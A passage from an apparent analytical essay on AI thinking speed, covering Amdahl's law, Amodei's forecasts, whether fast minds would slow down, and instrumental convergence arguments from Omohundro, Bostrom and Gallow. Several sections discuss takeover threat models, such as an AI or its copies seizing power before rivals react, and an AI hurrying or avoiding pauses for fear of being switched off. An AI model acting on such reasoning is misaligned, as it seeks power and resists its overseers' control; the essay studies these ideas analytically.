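| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

At p = 0.9, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speedup saves less than one per cent of the remaining time. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 at k = 1,000 makes the job about nine times faster. A very fast mind would therefore gain more by reducing its waiting than by thinking even faster. At k = 10, thinking faster can save more, because thinking still takes up a large part of the total time.

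The formula also shows that an AI could gain a dangerous lead even if Kelly is right about the mechanism. A ten-year weapons programme with p = 0.9 would take just over a year at k = 1,000. That is not instant, but a rival without AI would by then be only a tenth of the way through the same programme. If p were 0.5, the programme would take five years, leaving much more time for spies, sanctions or a rival's crash programme to work. Nobody has measured p for a plan to seize power, and it surely varies with the plan. Breaking into a computer network is mostly thinking and typing, while building an army of robots is mostly mining, manufacturing and transport.

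### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, tries to estimate which delays in the outside world would slow AI down and how much progress it could still make. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His forecasts therefore concern the combined effect of speed, numbers and intelligence.

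He rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks more intelligence will likewise help little where something else is the limit. He lists five such limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so the AI would have to wait for cells, animals, hardware, people and even existing software. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few collider results to choose between their theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws limit what is possible, including how much computing fits in a given space.

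Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time. His central forecast is that powerful AI would make biological discoveries come at least ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain implies that the outside world limits at most about a tenth of the work. The comparison is loose because his AI also makes better choices and has many copies.

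He offers some evidence for so high a figure. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people make many of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This supports Anissimov's claim that people can miss useful conclusions for decades. The repeated success of a few people is weaker evidence, since a first success also brings money, equipment and good students.

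Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. A fixed delay explains why he treats the two differently, even though both are roughly a hundredfold speedup. Suppose every line of research needs five year-long rounds of experiments, one after another. No line could be finished in a year, however many laboratories there were, but in ten years thousands of laboratories could each finish two.

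Clinical trials are the hardest test for Amodei's forecast. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that a trial might take one year with better drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI raised that to nine in ten, companies would need about 1.1 attempts per successful drug instead of ten, which would save a lot of money. But each attempt would still need doctors to recruit patients, patients to take the drug long enough for side effects to appear, and regulators to review the results.

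Asimov Press is right about side effects and regulators, but less so about recruitment. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. A very good drug could therefore have a much smaller trial, though the trial would still need three years to detect a harm that takes three years to appear.

Amodei's later writing keeps most of this picture. In August 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reported that he had repeated the tenfold forecast, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. His view of how fast AI itself will improve has changed more. In 2024 he said in a footnote that he expected AI to help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. By *The Adolescence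 of Technology* (January 2026), he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the footnote concerned how much smarter AI could speed up science outside AI. But they suggest that he now puts more weight on AI development, much of which happens inside computers.

In the January essay, Amodei writes that a country of 50 million such geniuses, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world." It could take control of existing robots or build new ones, and it could act through people, who already do a great deal for bosses they have never met. He says AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but he assumes, without explaining why, that the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Even a tenfold lead apparently worries him if it comes with enough numbers and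 talent. His position therefore gives little support to the hope that slow experiments will keep AI from dominating its rivals.

### Can a fast mind shorten the wait?

Amdahl's law treats p, the share of a task that can be sped up, as fixed. The main reply to this view is that a clever mind would increase that share or do other useful work while it waits.

Switching tasks is the easiest way to use the waiting time. A hundred projects like the ten-year one, each with nine years of thinking and one of waiting, contain 900 years of thinking, which takes about eleven months at k = 1,000. The mind could finish all hundred in under two years by working on some while it waits for others, but no single project would finish in less than a year. The hundred projects would also need a hundred sets of laboratories. Switching is very useful to a company that sells research, but much less useful to an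 AI whose plan has one crucial step that must happen before its rivals notice.

Local copies also save time. Gwern suggests that people entering the room could bring all the documentation they need and even a small part of the internet. At k = 365, the copy would be only a day out of date after a subjective year. But it can't contain what nobody wrote down. Gwern gives the example of a researcher who wants to combine the results of many published studies, finds that some leave out necessary numbers, and can only write to the scientists and wait. In a conflict, the missing facts would include an opponent's plans, which the opponent may not have made yet.

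The most ambitious idea is to simulate the world instead of testing it. One reader of Kelly's essay argued that scientists already experiment on detailed digital models, and that these experiments are a kind of thinking. Anissimov expects a fast civilisation to check each part of a model once and then run the model at millions of times real speed. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how well this can work, and its creators shared a Nobel Prize. Amodei points out that it did far better than decades of careful physics modelling. But its developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

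Simulation also has to be faster than reality to be worth doing. Anissimov himself notes that large computers in his day could simulate a few hundred atoms for only a few microseconds. To study a whole cell for a day, researchers would have done better to observe a real one. Faster hardware helps, but it helps much less with predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, cutting the initial error to a millionth of its size extends a forecast by only 20 days.

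The remaining option is to redesign the slow steps themselves. Amodei suggests that AI could develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the way trials work. Some of the slowest steps are people, and Gwern argues that employers will have reasons to remove them. As AI tools get faster, the person using them accounts for a growing share of the time a task takes, approaching 100%. Once an AI is even slightly better at using the tools, a company in a hurry will want to replace the person. An AI wouldn't have to overcome its owners' resistance to remove these human delays, because the owners would want them removed.

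Redesigning a process to make it faster is itself limited at first by the speed of the outside world. Existing construction crews have to build the new accelerator at their usual pace, and a faster laboratory method has to be checked against the slow one it replaces. Taking two years to remove a one-year wait makes sense if many projects will benefit, but not for a single urgent one. Employers can replace their own staff but not their regulators or customers. An AI that wanted power would have more difficulty, because other people control many of the steps it would most need to speed up. It would need their permission to automate a chip factory or take over a port, and if it could do these things without permission, it would already have much of the power it wanted.

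## The view that a fast mind would choose to slow down

A mind running at high speed would consciously experience long waits for cells, factories and regulators. This could be so unpleasant that the mind would slow itself down, however much power it gave up. Readers of Cannell's 2011 essay on the artificial cortex raised this objection in the comments, and he argued with them about it at length.

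### A month for every sentence

The main objector took Cannell's speedup of k = 1,000,000 and calculated what the mind would experience. One second outside is more than eleven days inside. Turning the page of a paper book takes about ten days, and a friend's three-second sentence lasts about a month. The mind could message a million people at once to fill the time, but it would wait weeks or months for each answer. Even that is optimistic, since a reply that takes half a minute to type would take almost a year to arrive.

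Cannell had compared his fast mind to a writer who shuts out the world to finish a book. The objector thought solitary confinement was a better comparison. A writer who disappears for two years is a remarkable recluse, and the fast mind would experience two years alone in about a minute. Few hermits have gone ten years without human contact, and the mind would experience that much isolation in less than six minutes. The objector expected a human-like mind either to go mad or to change its personality so much that it had little in common with people. Either outcome would spoil Cannell's plan, which relied on the fast mind understanding human readers well enough to convert them.

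Parts of this picture are too bleak. The mind would have almost nobody to talk to, but it would have plenty to study, because it would download its books instead of turning pages. Another reader calculated that a connection of one gigabyte per second would still deliver a kilobyte per subjective second. At that rate, a plain-text book of 500 kilobytes would arrive in about eight subjective minutes. People read roughly 250 words a minute, or about 25 bytes a second, so text would arrive forty times faster than the mind could read it.

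### A fast brain in a fast room

In *and everyone gets a robot pony*, the biologist PZ Myers (2012) responded to people who hoped to scan a brain, run it as software and then speed it up. He started from the brain's need for a body and surroundings, and objected that brains depend on timing. Some cells respond to whether their inputs arrive together, and connections strengthen or weaken depending on when signals reach them, so he doubted that anyone could simply speed up a brain without disrupting the whole system.

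A commenter called Andrew G. replied that the timing is part of the simulation. If one simulated cell fires two milliseconds before another, it still does so when the computer runs the simulation faster. Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, compared the brain to a simulated V-8 engine, which would blow up at 10,000 revolutions per minute. But that confuses the speed of the engine with the speed of the simulation. A faster computer can take one second to simulate an hour of an engine turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the engine won't blow up.

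Ranum had a better example from his own work. He once helped move an operating system to faster hardware, and some of its code assumed that a disk would be ready after a certain number of clock ticks. The ticks got shorter but the disk didn't get faster, which caused problems. A sped-up brain would have the same trouble with anything that hadn't sped up, such as a microphone in an ordinary room.

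Myers's fallback argument was that the brain would be running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank unless somebody also accelerated a model of the whole universe. Andrew G., a commenter, replied that a simulated body and some ordinary mechanics would be enough, unless the person wanted a physics laboratory. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that a faster computer can speed up the brain and its virtual surroundings by the same factor. The person inside couldn't hold a live conversation with slower minds outside, but could still exchange text, audio and video files with them.

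Researchers planning whole-brain emulation had already included a simulated body and environment in their plans. In 2008 they estimated that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. Even a fairly simple model of the brain's neurons would take about a million trillion, so the surroundings would add less than a thousandth to the computation required. The researchers thought a cruder environment would be enough for testing but might feel confining to anyone who had to live in it.

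Myers was wrong about timing, and his deprivation tank is avoidable if the brain and the room run on the same kind of computer. Cannell's cortex was a harder case because it ran on special circuits that sped up its thinking without speeding up graphics chips, which is why he had put it in a dark room. In the 2011 comments, he suggested that it could move between worlds at different speeds. At human speed, it would have detailed surroundings and ordinary people; at k = 1,000, something like a crude video game, shared with other minds at that speed; and at k = 1,000,000, a text terminal and any other minds that fast. Simulated friends would take far more computation than simulated furniture, because each of them needs a brain too.

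A fast mind might also run short of information. A commenter imagined a very fast Einstein trapped in a tiny box and predicted that he would go completely mad from having so little data to analyse. The commenter argued that if thought speeds up a thousandfold, access to data must speed up at least as much. That may be right for a human-like mind, but much of the data can come from inside the box. Ten million books, at five hours each, would give Einstein about 5,700 years of non-stop reading, which would take two days by the clock at k = 1,000,000. He still couldn't get news from inside the box, including the results of experiments, and a physicist might mind that more than the quiet.

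### Hermits, pauses and fast friends

Cannell accepted that a millionfold speedup would drive a significant share of people mad, but not everyone. Some people have lived alone for months or years, and another reader thought that someone with a monk's temperament might do quite well. Whoever built the mind would only need to find one such person to copy. Still, a mind that never slowed down from that speed would live through a thousand years every nine hours, and no one has been observed living alone for that long.

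A better reply is that the mind doesn't have to run at full speed all the time. One reader suggested that it could add a few "sleep" instructions to its own program after sending a message and remove them when the answer came.

Suppose a reply is due in one hour and the mind has 100 subjective hours of work left. At k = 1,000, the work takes six minutes. If the mind can't pause, it then has to wait 54 minutes, which is 900 subjective hours, or more than five weeks. A mind that can pause skips this wait by stopping when the work is done and restarting when the reply arrives. In general, a mind that can't pause has kD − W subjective hours to fill, where D is the number of clock hours until the reply and W is the number of subjective hours of work, provided the work is done before the reply arrives.

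The mind could also avoid the wait by running at k = 100 throughout, since the work would then take exactly an hour. But it would finish 54 minutes later than if it had worked quickly and paused. If anyone can use the result early, pausing is better than slowing down.

A paused mind needs something to wake it. At k = 1,000, a simple program could watch for messages using little computation, but the mind would have to trust the program to recognise trouble. It would also have to trust whoever controlled the computer not to switch it off or alter it while it was paused. An AI in a contest with rivals might not want to take that risk often.

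More importantly, pausing removes only the waiting. A plan that takes ten years of thought still takes ten subjective years, however often the mind pauses, and if it works alone, it spends those years alone. It could slow down now and then to see its friends, but this would greatly reduce its average speed. Suppose an emulated person wants one hour of conversation with ordinary people for every fifteen hours of other activity. At k = 1,000, the fifteen hours take 54 seconds and the conversation takes an hour. Sixteen subjective hours therefore take just over an hour of clock time, an average speedup of a little under 16. At k = 1,000,000, the average is still only about 16. This is Amdahl's law again, since the conversation can't be sped up and so limits the average.

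A sociable mind with slow friends would thus give up nearly all of its speed, perhaps happily, but competition might prevent it from doing so. Sandberg expects each actor to settle at the speed where the drawbacks of going faster offset the benefits, and for an emulated person loneliness would be one of the drawbacks. But he notes that in some markets the fastest competitor wins everything, which can push people to speed up even when it hurts them. A lonely mind with a dangerous rival might therefore run much faster than it would like.

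Company at the same speed would remove the need to slow down, and Cannell pointed out that anybody who could build one such brain could build two or three. The objector replied that minds with enough fast company would be unlikely to care much about humans, with whom they could barely communicate. This reply concedes that the minds might stay sane, but three sane minds that have lost interest in people could be more dangerous than one mad one. The arrangement might not suit the minds either, since three people shut up together for a subjective century may get as tired of each other as one person would of being alone.

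Another reader thought the mind could bring whatever it cared about onto its own machines. The reader's example was Haskell, a programming language with code libraries maintained by volunteers. If a fast mind submitted improvements to a library, it would wait subjective years for people to review them. So it would instead copy the library and spend months or years of its own time rewriting it. Seconds or minutes after starting, in human time, it would tell the maintainers that their version was obsolete. The objector asked how many programmers would want to spend months doing this in solitary confinement, and somebody suggested in reply that a programmer would want to.

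A fast mind can bring self-contained interests such as code and mathematics into an environment that runs at its own speed. But it can't copy the people who use a software library it works on, and if it wants to know whether a sick friend has recovered, it has to wait as long as the illness takes. A mind interested mainly in other people would find very little to bring inside.

After these replies, the objection still applies to an emulated person who has ordinary human needs, runs alone and can't pause. That person would have strong reason to slow down, and the owners would have reason to allow it, because a person who goes mad is of little use to them. An emulated person who can pause escapes the empty waiting but still faces long stretches of solitary work. Fast companions, or an edit that removes the need for company, would solve most of the remaining problem.

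The objection hardly applies to present language models, at least as an argument about waiting. A model does no computing between messages, so even if it feels something while it runs, it would not feel the delay. Long isolated runs might harm such a system in some other way, but finding out would require experiments, because imagining oneself in its place can't settle the question.

### Inside a fast society

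Two or three companions are a small step towards the virtual world Hutter imagines, where many simulated people, based on brain scans, live, compete and follow fashions much as people do now. Because everything in that world speeds up together, a three-second sentence still feels three seconds long to the inhabitants. They see the people outside as slower, but no less intelligent.

Outsiders could at first record what went on and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. At a speedup of k = 1,000, watching one day's recording at a natural pace would take a thousand days. The insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, passing on information as fast as a human brain could take it in. Hutter expects even this to fail eventually, as the difference in speed grows.

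Running fast in such a society would be more like emigrating than like solitary confinement. People would have neighbours and colleagues, but someone running at k = 1,000 would age nearly three years for every day that a husband or wife left behind aged. Some people would refuse to go, or would come back. Others wouldn't mind, particularly if everyone they cared about had come too, and their children would never have known anyone outside.

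Hutter also notes that extra computing power can be used to add inhabitants rather than speed up existing ones. A computer that could run one mind at k = 1,000 might instead run ten at k = 100, or a thousand at ordinary speed, if the computing power needed depends only on the total amount of thinking. A mind that wanted company would then have to run more slowly. This may be the most realistic way for sociable minds to end up slower, and it doesn't require any of them to be unhappy.

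### When light seems slow

Fast minds would be cut off from one another if they were far enough apart. In a second LessWrong essay, Cannell argued that the effect of message delay on a society depends on how quickly its members think. When news travelled on foot and took months to cross a continent, local groups developed ideas much faster than they could share them, so dialects became separate languages and cultures drifted apart. A message can now cross the world in about 200 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough for conversation, and Cannell thought cultures had begun to converge.

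Speeding up the minds would reverse this, because signals can't speed up with them.

| Speedup factor (k) | Distance light travels in one subjective second | How long a 200-millisecond delay seems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 kilometres | about 3 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 300 metres | about 2.3 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 centimetres | about 6.3 years |

Cannell got two of these distances wrong. In the argument over his first essay, he wrote that light would seem to move at 300 centimetres a second at k = 1,000,000, instead of 300 metres. His second essay corrects that figure but gives 300 centimetres for k = 1,000,000,000, instead of 30. Neither mistake harms his argument, and correcting the second strengthens it, because the fastest minds would be even more isolated than he thought.

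Cannell concluded that at k = 1,000,000, minds could talk in real time only within the same building. At k = 1,000,000,000, the world would in effect be as large as it was in prehistoric times. New cultures would form and play out their histories in moments, and probably no world government or single market would hold together. Sending anything far away would take too long to be worthwhile, so fast civilisations would explore virtual worlds and neglect outer space. He thought this might bear on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens despite the vast number of stars.

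A milder version of this already exists. One commenter noted that trading computers react so quickly that they can't usefully exchange messages with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because the market changes before a message arrives. Sandberg notes more generally that a large, fast system will have parts that can't affect one another within a single processing step, and that prices may differ between them.

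But slow messages don't always break up a society. At k = 1,000,000 the delay would be a few subjective days, and the Roman Empire governed provinces that a letter took weeks to reach. Trading computers in two cities can follow one firm's strategy without exchanging messages every millisecond, because they already have the same instructions. Copies of an AI with the same goals and fixed weights could do the same, and they would have less reason to drift apart than human colonists had. A group of copies that wanted to seize power could probably tolerate a delay of two subjective days.

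Delays of six years would be much harder to manage, but a brain-like mind may be unable to run at k = 1,000,000,000. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 75 metres a second, according to a passage that Myers quotes, so a signal can cross a 15-centimetre brain in two milliseconds. An emulation running a billion times faster would have two trillionths of a second for the same crossing, and light travels only 0.6 millimetres in that time. Even if the emulation could work with connections ten times slower, its hardware would have to fit into about six millimetres, whereas Cannell allowed it the space of a desktop computer. At k = 1,000,000, light could travel 60 centimetres in the time available, so the lower speed is more plausible, and at that speed the case for fragmentation is weaker.

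The commenters mostly attacked the claim that fast minds would turn inward. Several thought that Cannell was giving AIs a human sort of impatience. One said that if watching a bullet cross a room became boring, it would be easy to sleep for a few milliseconds. The same trick works for space travel. A signal from the nearest star takes over four years to arrive, which is more than four million subjective years at k = 1,000,000, but a mind that pauses after launching a probe waits for none of them. (Whether it would care about a result so far ahead depends partly on whether it discounts the future by subjective time or by the clock.)

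They also replied that what most fast minds want hardly matters. If a million civilisations stay at home and one sends out machines to collect matter and energy, that one will eventually control nearly everything. A commenter added that Cannell himself expected Earth to split into a vast number of isolated cultures, and that it would be surprising if none of them ever tried to expand beyond it.

Hutter gives reasons why virtual minds might turn inward and why they might expand. He thinks people have recently become more interested in exploring virtual worlds, partly because they can design these worlds to suit themselves and because space is expensive. But he also expects competition among virtual minds to favour those that want more computing power. Once they had turned a fixed amount of matter into the best possible computers, they could get more power only by expanding.

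The commenters' reply assumes that nobody would stop the exceptional mind that chose to leave. A few closely related minds might all agree to stay at home, or a strong authority could forbid launches. But Cannell argued that very fast societies would be too divided for any such authority to last.

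## The view that an AI would seek speed to serve its goals

Loneliness and impatience are human reasons to slow down, and most of the commenters who disagreed with Cannell thought an AI need not feel either. An AI might care about its speed the way people care about the speed of their internet connection, because it lets them get more done. If so, we could expect it to want to think faster even if we didn't know whether its thinking feels like anything.

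### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 conference talk, "The Basic AI Drives", transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, or finds a way to learn faster, it will play better for the rest of its existence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot should do this as early as possible, because it spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs. It should also acquire money and computers quickly, so that it can use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them.

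Nick Bostrom developed the idea further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes better technology and more resources, and speed comes up under both. An AI could think faster by running more efficient algorithms on the same hardware or by using more hardware.

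Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom thinks is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have a good reason to file their tax returns, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. An AI could likewise seek speed because it had a good reason to, without feeling any urge.

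A simple model shows how speed could help. Suppose an AI has one hour to choose a plan, and each hour of thought at human pace produces one candidate, with a quality drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates has an average quality of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 at human speed, 0.91 at 10 times human speed and 0.999 at 1,000 times. If a perfect plan is worth $1,000, going from 10 to 1,000 times human speed adds about $90, which may be less than the cost of the extra electricity. If a perfect plan is worth $1 billion, the same change adds about $90 million.

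Omohundro's rule is that a rational system should divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each part contributes equally to its goals. A chess robot would therefore stop buying speed once another dollar spent on chess books would win it more games than another dollar spent on speed.

Speed is useful to this kind of AI only if its goals concern the outside world and extra thinking by a certain time would help achieve them. The AI also needs some control over its hardware or software, and the benefits of speeding up must outweigh the drawbacks. Time usually matters because of a deadline or a rival, but an AI with neither may still have to hurry. Suppose it wants to prove a theorem, doesn't care when, and faces a 1% chance each day of being switched off for good. If the proof takes 1,000 days, the AI has only about one chance in 23,000 of finishing. At k = 1,000, the proof takes one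 day, and the AI has a 99% chance of finishing.

Bostrom thinks the reason becomes very strong for an AI with fairly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the whole future to suit itself. He says the situation is much less clear when an AI faces others as powerful as itself.

### How an AI counts time

Whether a fast AI minds waiting depends on the role time plays in its goals. Suppose its goal is to get as many people as possible vaccinated by 1 January 2030. At k = 1,000,000, the wait for a shipment of vaccine might last thousands of subjective years, but that wouldn't matter to the AI, because its goal depends only on how many people have had the vaccine by that date. It would run fast whenever more thinking would lead to more vaccinations. Several of Cannell's commenters had this sort of AI in mind when they said it could wait as long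 as necessary.

Another AI might earn a unit of reward for every step of its own processing. At k = 1,000, it would earn a thousand times as much per hour, so it would want speed even without a deadline or a rival. The steps wouldn't have to achieve anything. Omohundro describes a chess robot that wants to maximize the win count in its internal record. It could keep adding to the count without playing chess, and a faster processor would let it add faster.

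Even this AI would sometimes prefer to run slowly. If it had a fixed store of fuel, running faster would use it up sooner. Chips also tend to use more energy per step at higher clock speeds, so the AI could expect to complete more steps in total by running slowly, unless it thought someone would switch it off before the fuel ran out.

An AI might also discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the longer it has to wait. If it discounts by subjective time, thinking faster makes outside events seem further off. The table shows how much weight it would give a benefit that arrives tomorrow if each subjective year of waiting reduces that weight by 5%.

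| Speedup factor (k) | Subjective time until tomorrow | Weight of a benefit tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.9999 |
| 365 | 1 year | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | about 10⁻⁶¹ |

At k = 1,000,000, this AI would prefer a single benefit now to 10⁵⁰ such benefits tomorrow, roughly one for every atom in the Earth. It would either neglect the outside world or, if it cared about outside results, slow down or pause.

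More modest speeds could still suit the AI. At k = 1,000, it would accept the 13% loss on tomorrow's benefit if the extra thinking made the benefit at least 15% larger. But a benefit ten years away would be 10,000 subjective years away, and no realistic improvement could make up for that delay.

Speed would not help the AI much with self-contained work either. If a proof takes one subjective year, the AI discounts the proof's value by 5% whether that year lasts twelve months or 30 seconds of clock time. It would gain from finishing sooner only if somebody might interrupt it or prove the theorem first.

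Developers could build an AI like this by accident. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good actions, the usual method discounts each reward by the number of steps before it arrives. A system that looks about 100 steps ahead plans 100 seconds ahead if it acts once a second, but only a tenth of a second ahead if it acts a thousand times a second. Unless its developers adjusted the discount, speeding the system up would shorten the period it plans for.

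An AI that discounts by subjective time might refuse to speed up. At human speed, it cares about next year. It would know that a version of itself running a million times faster would not, and might treat the speedup as a threat to its goals. Omohundro expects AIs to think hard before modifying themselves, because even a subtle change to their goals could have terrible results by their present standards.

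One of Cannell's commenters doubted that a fast AI would discount the future by subjective time. The commenter thought the natural discount rate depended on how long the machine expected to last and how far ahead it could predict better than by guessing. If its owners plan to replace it in three years, thinking faster doesn't change the date, though it might help the AI predict a little further ahead, which would give it a reason to care about more of the future. This seems right for an AI that discounts because it is uncertain. But a designer could still build an AI that discounts out of pure impatience, and then the result would depend on whether the designer measured the wait in clock time or in steps.

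Discounting also rules out fewer long projects than it seems to. Bostrom considers an AI that discounts exponentially and can keep sending out space probes to collect resources. The value and the cost of a probe launched 100 million years from now are both almost zero today, so the AI will still have reason to launch it when the time comes. The important delay is between paying for something and getting the benefit. For an AI that counts subjective years at k = 1,000,000, that delay is about 2,700 years even for a spare part that arrives the day after it is ordered.

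### Pleasure and pain at high speed

Some AIs might value their own experiences, as people do. If a pleasant hour at k = 1,000 were as good for an AI as a thousand pleasant hours, it would have the same motive to speed up as the AI that earns reward for each step. If the hour were painful, it would have an equally strong motive to slow down or stop. But if an hour of clock time counts as one hour at any speed, thinking faster would not change how good a pleasant hour is for the AI.

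Many people find it obvious that felt duration is what matters. Carl Shulman and Bostrom relied on this view in 2021 when they argued that digital minds might one day account for most of the world's welfare. Mogensen thinks the view loses its appeal once anyone tries to say what felt duration is, and he examines two explanations.

One explanation is that time seems slow when we notice our thoughts running fast compared with the events around us. People often report this in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because more thoughts and memories pass during it. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, for example by drawing attention to it, but that is a difference in intensity,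 not duration.

The other explanation is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when more frames fit into a second. Some animals seem to see more frames per second than people do. A light that flickers more than about 60 times a second looks steady to a human, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146 times a second. Mogensen objects that a mind could have continuous experience, with no frames to count. If we said that such a mind has one long experience between waking and sleeping, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

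He tries to rescue the frame theory by supposing that people are briefly unconscious between frames, so a faster frame rate could fill the gaps with more pain. But this increase has a limit, however fast the mind runs. If each frame lasted 30 milliseconds and each gap 70, closing all the gaps would multiply the pain by 100/30, or about 3.3. And on this account the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time, so objective duration still matters.

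Perhaps the best-known argument that felt duration matters involves running the same mind at different speeds. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recording to simulate her life several times on a computer. One simulation takes decades and another less than an hour, but each simulated woman has the same experiences and can't tell how fast she is running. It seems natural to conclude that their lives feel equally good, so clock time can't be what matters.

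Mogensen replies that we can't call the lives indistinguishable until we decide which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, they are very different, because ten minutes in, one woman is still a newborn and the other may be at school. If we compare them by subjective time, we have assumed what the argument was meant to prove. He also argues that finding some way to pair up matching moments isn't enough. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second in one case and two seconds in another. We can pair each moment in the first case with a matching moment in the second, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

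This example shows that two experiences can match at every moment and still not be equally bad. However, it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure. The mind does twice as much processing in two seconds as in one, so someone who measures pain by the amount of mental activity would also say that the longer pain is worse. The simulated lives separate the two views, because their clock time changes while the processing stays the same. If we measured by the clock, we would have to count a subjective year of agony at k = 1,000,000 as only about 30 seconds of pain, which is hard to accept.

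*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that its author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the opposite view. It first argues that subjective time can run at a different rate from the clock. In its thought experiment, a warlock slows everything in a person's brain while you talk to them. If their experience didn't slow too, it would get ahead of the conversation, and they would experience hearing you before you had spoken.

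The thesis then argues that speed of thought is a good basis for measuring welfare, whereas Mogensen thinks felt duration is irrelevant if speed of thought explains it. The argument depends on what welfare is. Welfare might be a quantity of something valuable that exists in the universe, with people as its containers, or it might matter only because it matters to somebody. On the second view, a faster mind has more happen to it in the same hour, so the hour contains more that is good or bad for it. We already judge happiness and suffering from the point of view of the person who has them, and the thesis holds that we should judge duration the same way.

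Mogensen could reply that people may be nothing more than their experiences, in which case there is no separate subject for more to happen to. The thesis acknowledges that this reply raises complications. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge and accepts that a better theory of felt duration might answer it.

What an AI would do depends on which measure of time it uses, even if that measure is mistaken. An AI that wanted as much subjective pleasure as possible would speed up even if Mogensen were right. One reader of the thesis suggested that subjective time and clock time matter only so far as the individual cares about them. The reader cared about subjective time because of their own state, and about clock time because they might miss a chance to change the world. An AI with both concerns would have to decide how much of the outside world it was willing to miss.

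### Useful to have, but not always worth seeking

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to conclude that an AI will probably pursue something because it would be useful to the AI. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To know whether an AI will seek to improve itself, we have to know what that would require, what the risks are and what else the AI could be doing.

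His example is a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If she stopped to improve her mind, you would just have to wait longer for the milk.

Whether speeding up saves Sia time depends on how long the improvement takes. If a task includes T minutes of thinking, and it takes c minutes to make her think k times faster, she saves time when c is less than T × (1 − 1/k). If she needs six minutes to plan her trip, going to k = 1,000 is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about six minutes. She could change a setting in that time, but not design a new chip. If she had a thousand errands that each needed six minutes of thinking, the same speedup could take almost a hundred hours and still be worthwhile. Omohundro's argument therefore works best for an AI that expects a long future, since it can make up the time spent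 on the improvement over many tasks.

Gallow also tests Bostrom's claim with decision theory. He supposes that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether we can then predict her choices better than by chance. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. He still finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that keep her desires as they are and that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency for her to improve her own thinking.

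The tendency towards more choices later might somewhat favor speed, because a faster AI can often consider and carry out more actions before a deadline. But Gallow warns that having more choices isn't the same as having more power or resources. Bostrom could also reply that an AI's goals won't be random, since people build AI systems to do particular jobs, and many jobs benefit from faster thinking. Gallow says that if we train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to do that task than to want something else, although he sets this aside for the sake of argument. So his result weakens the claim that almost any AI would want speed, but it has less bearing on the AIs companies are likely to build.

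An AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, doesn't need to think a thousand times faster than a person to achieve it. Bostrom argues that it could still use extra resources, because after making the paperclips it could count them again and again to become slightly more certain that there were 32. But it would keep checking only if doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. Suppose one check leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake and a second leaves one in a million. A third check can then improve its chance of success by at most one in a million, so even a tiny penalty for using electricity would be enough to stop it.

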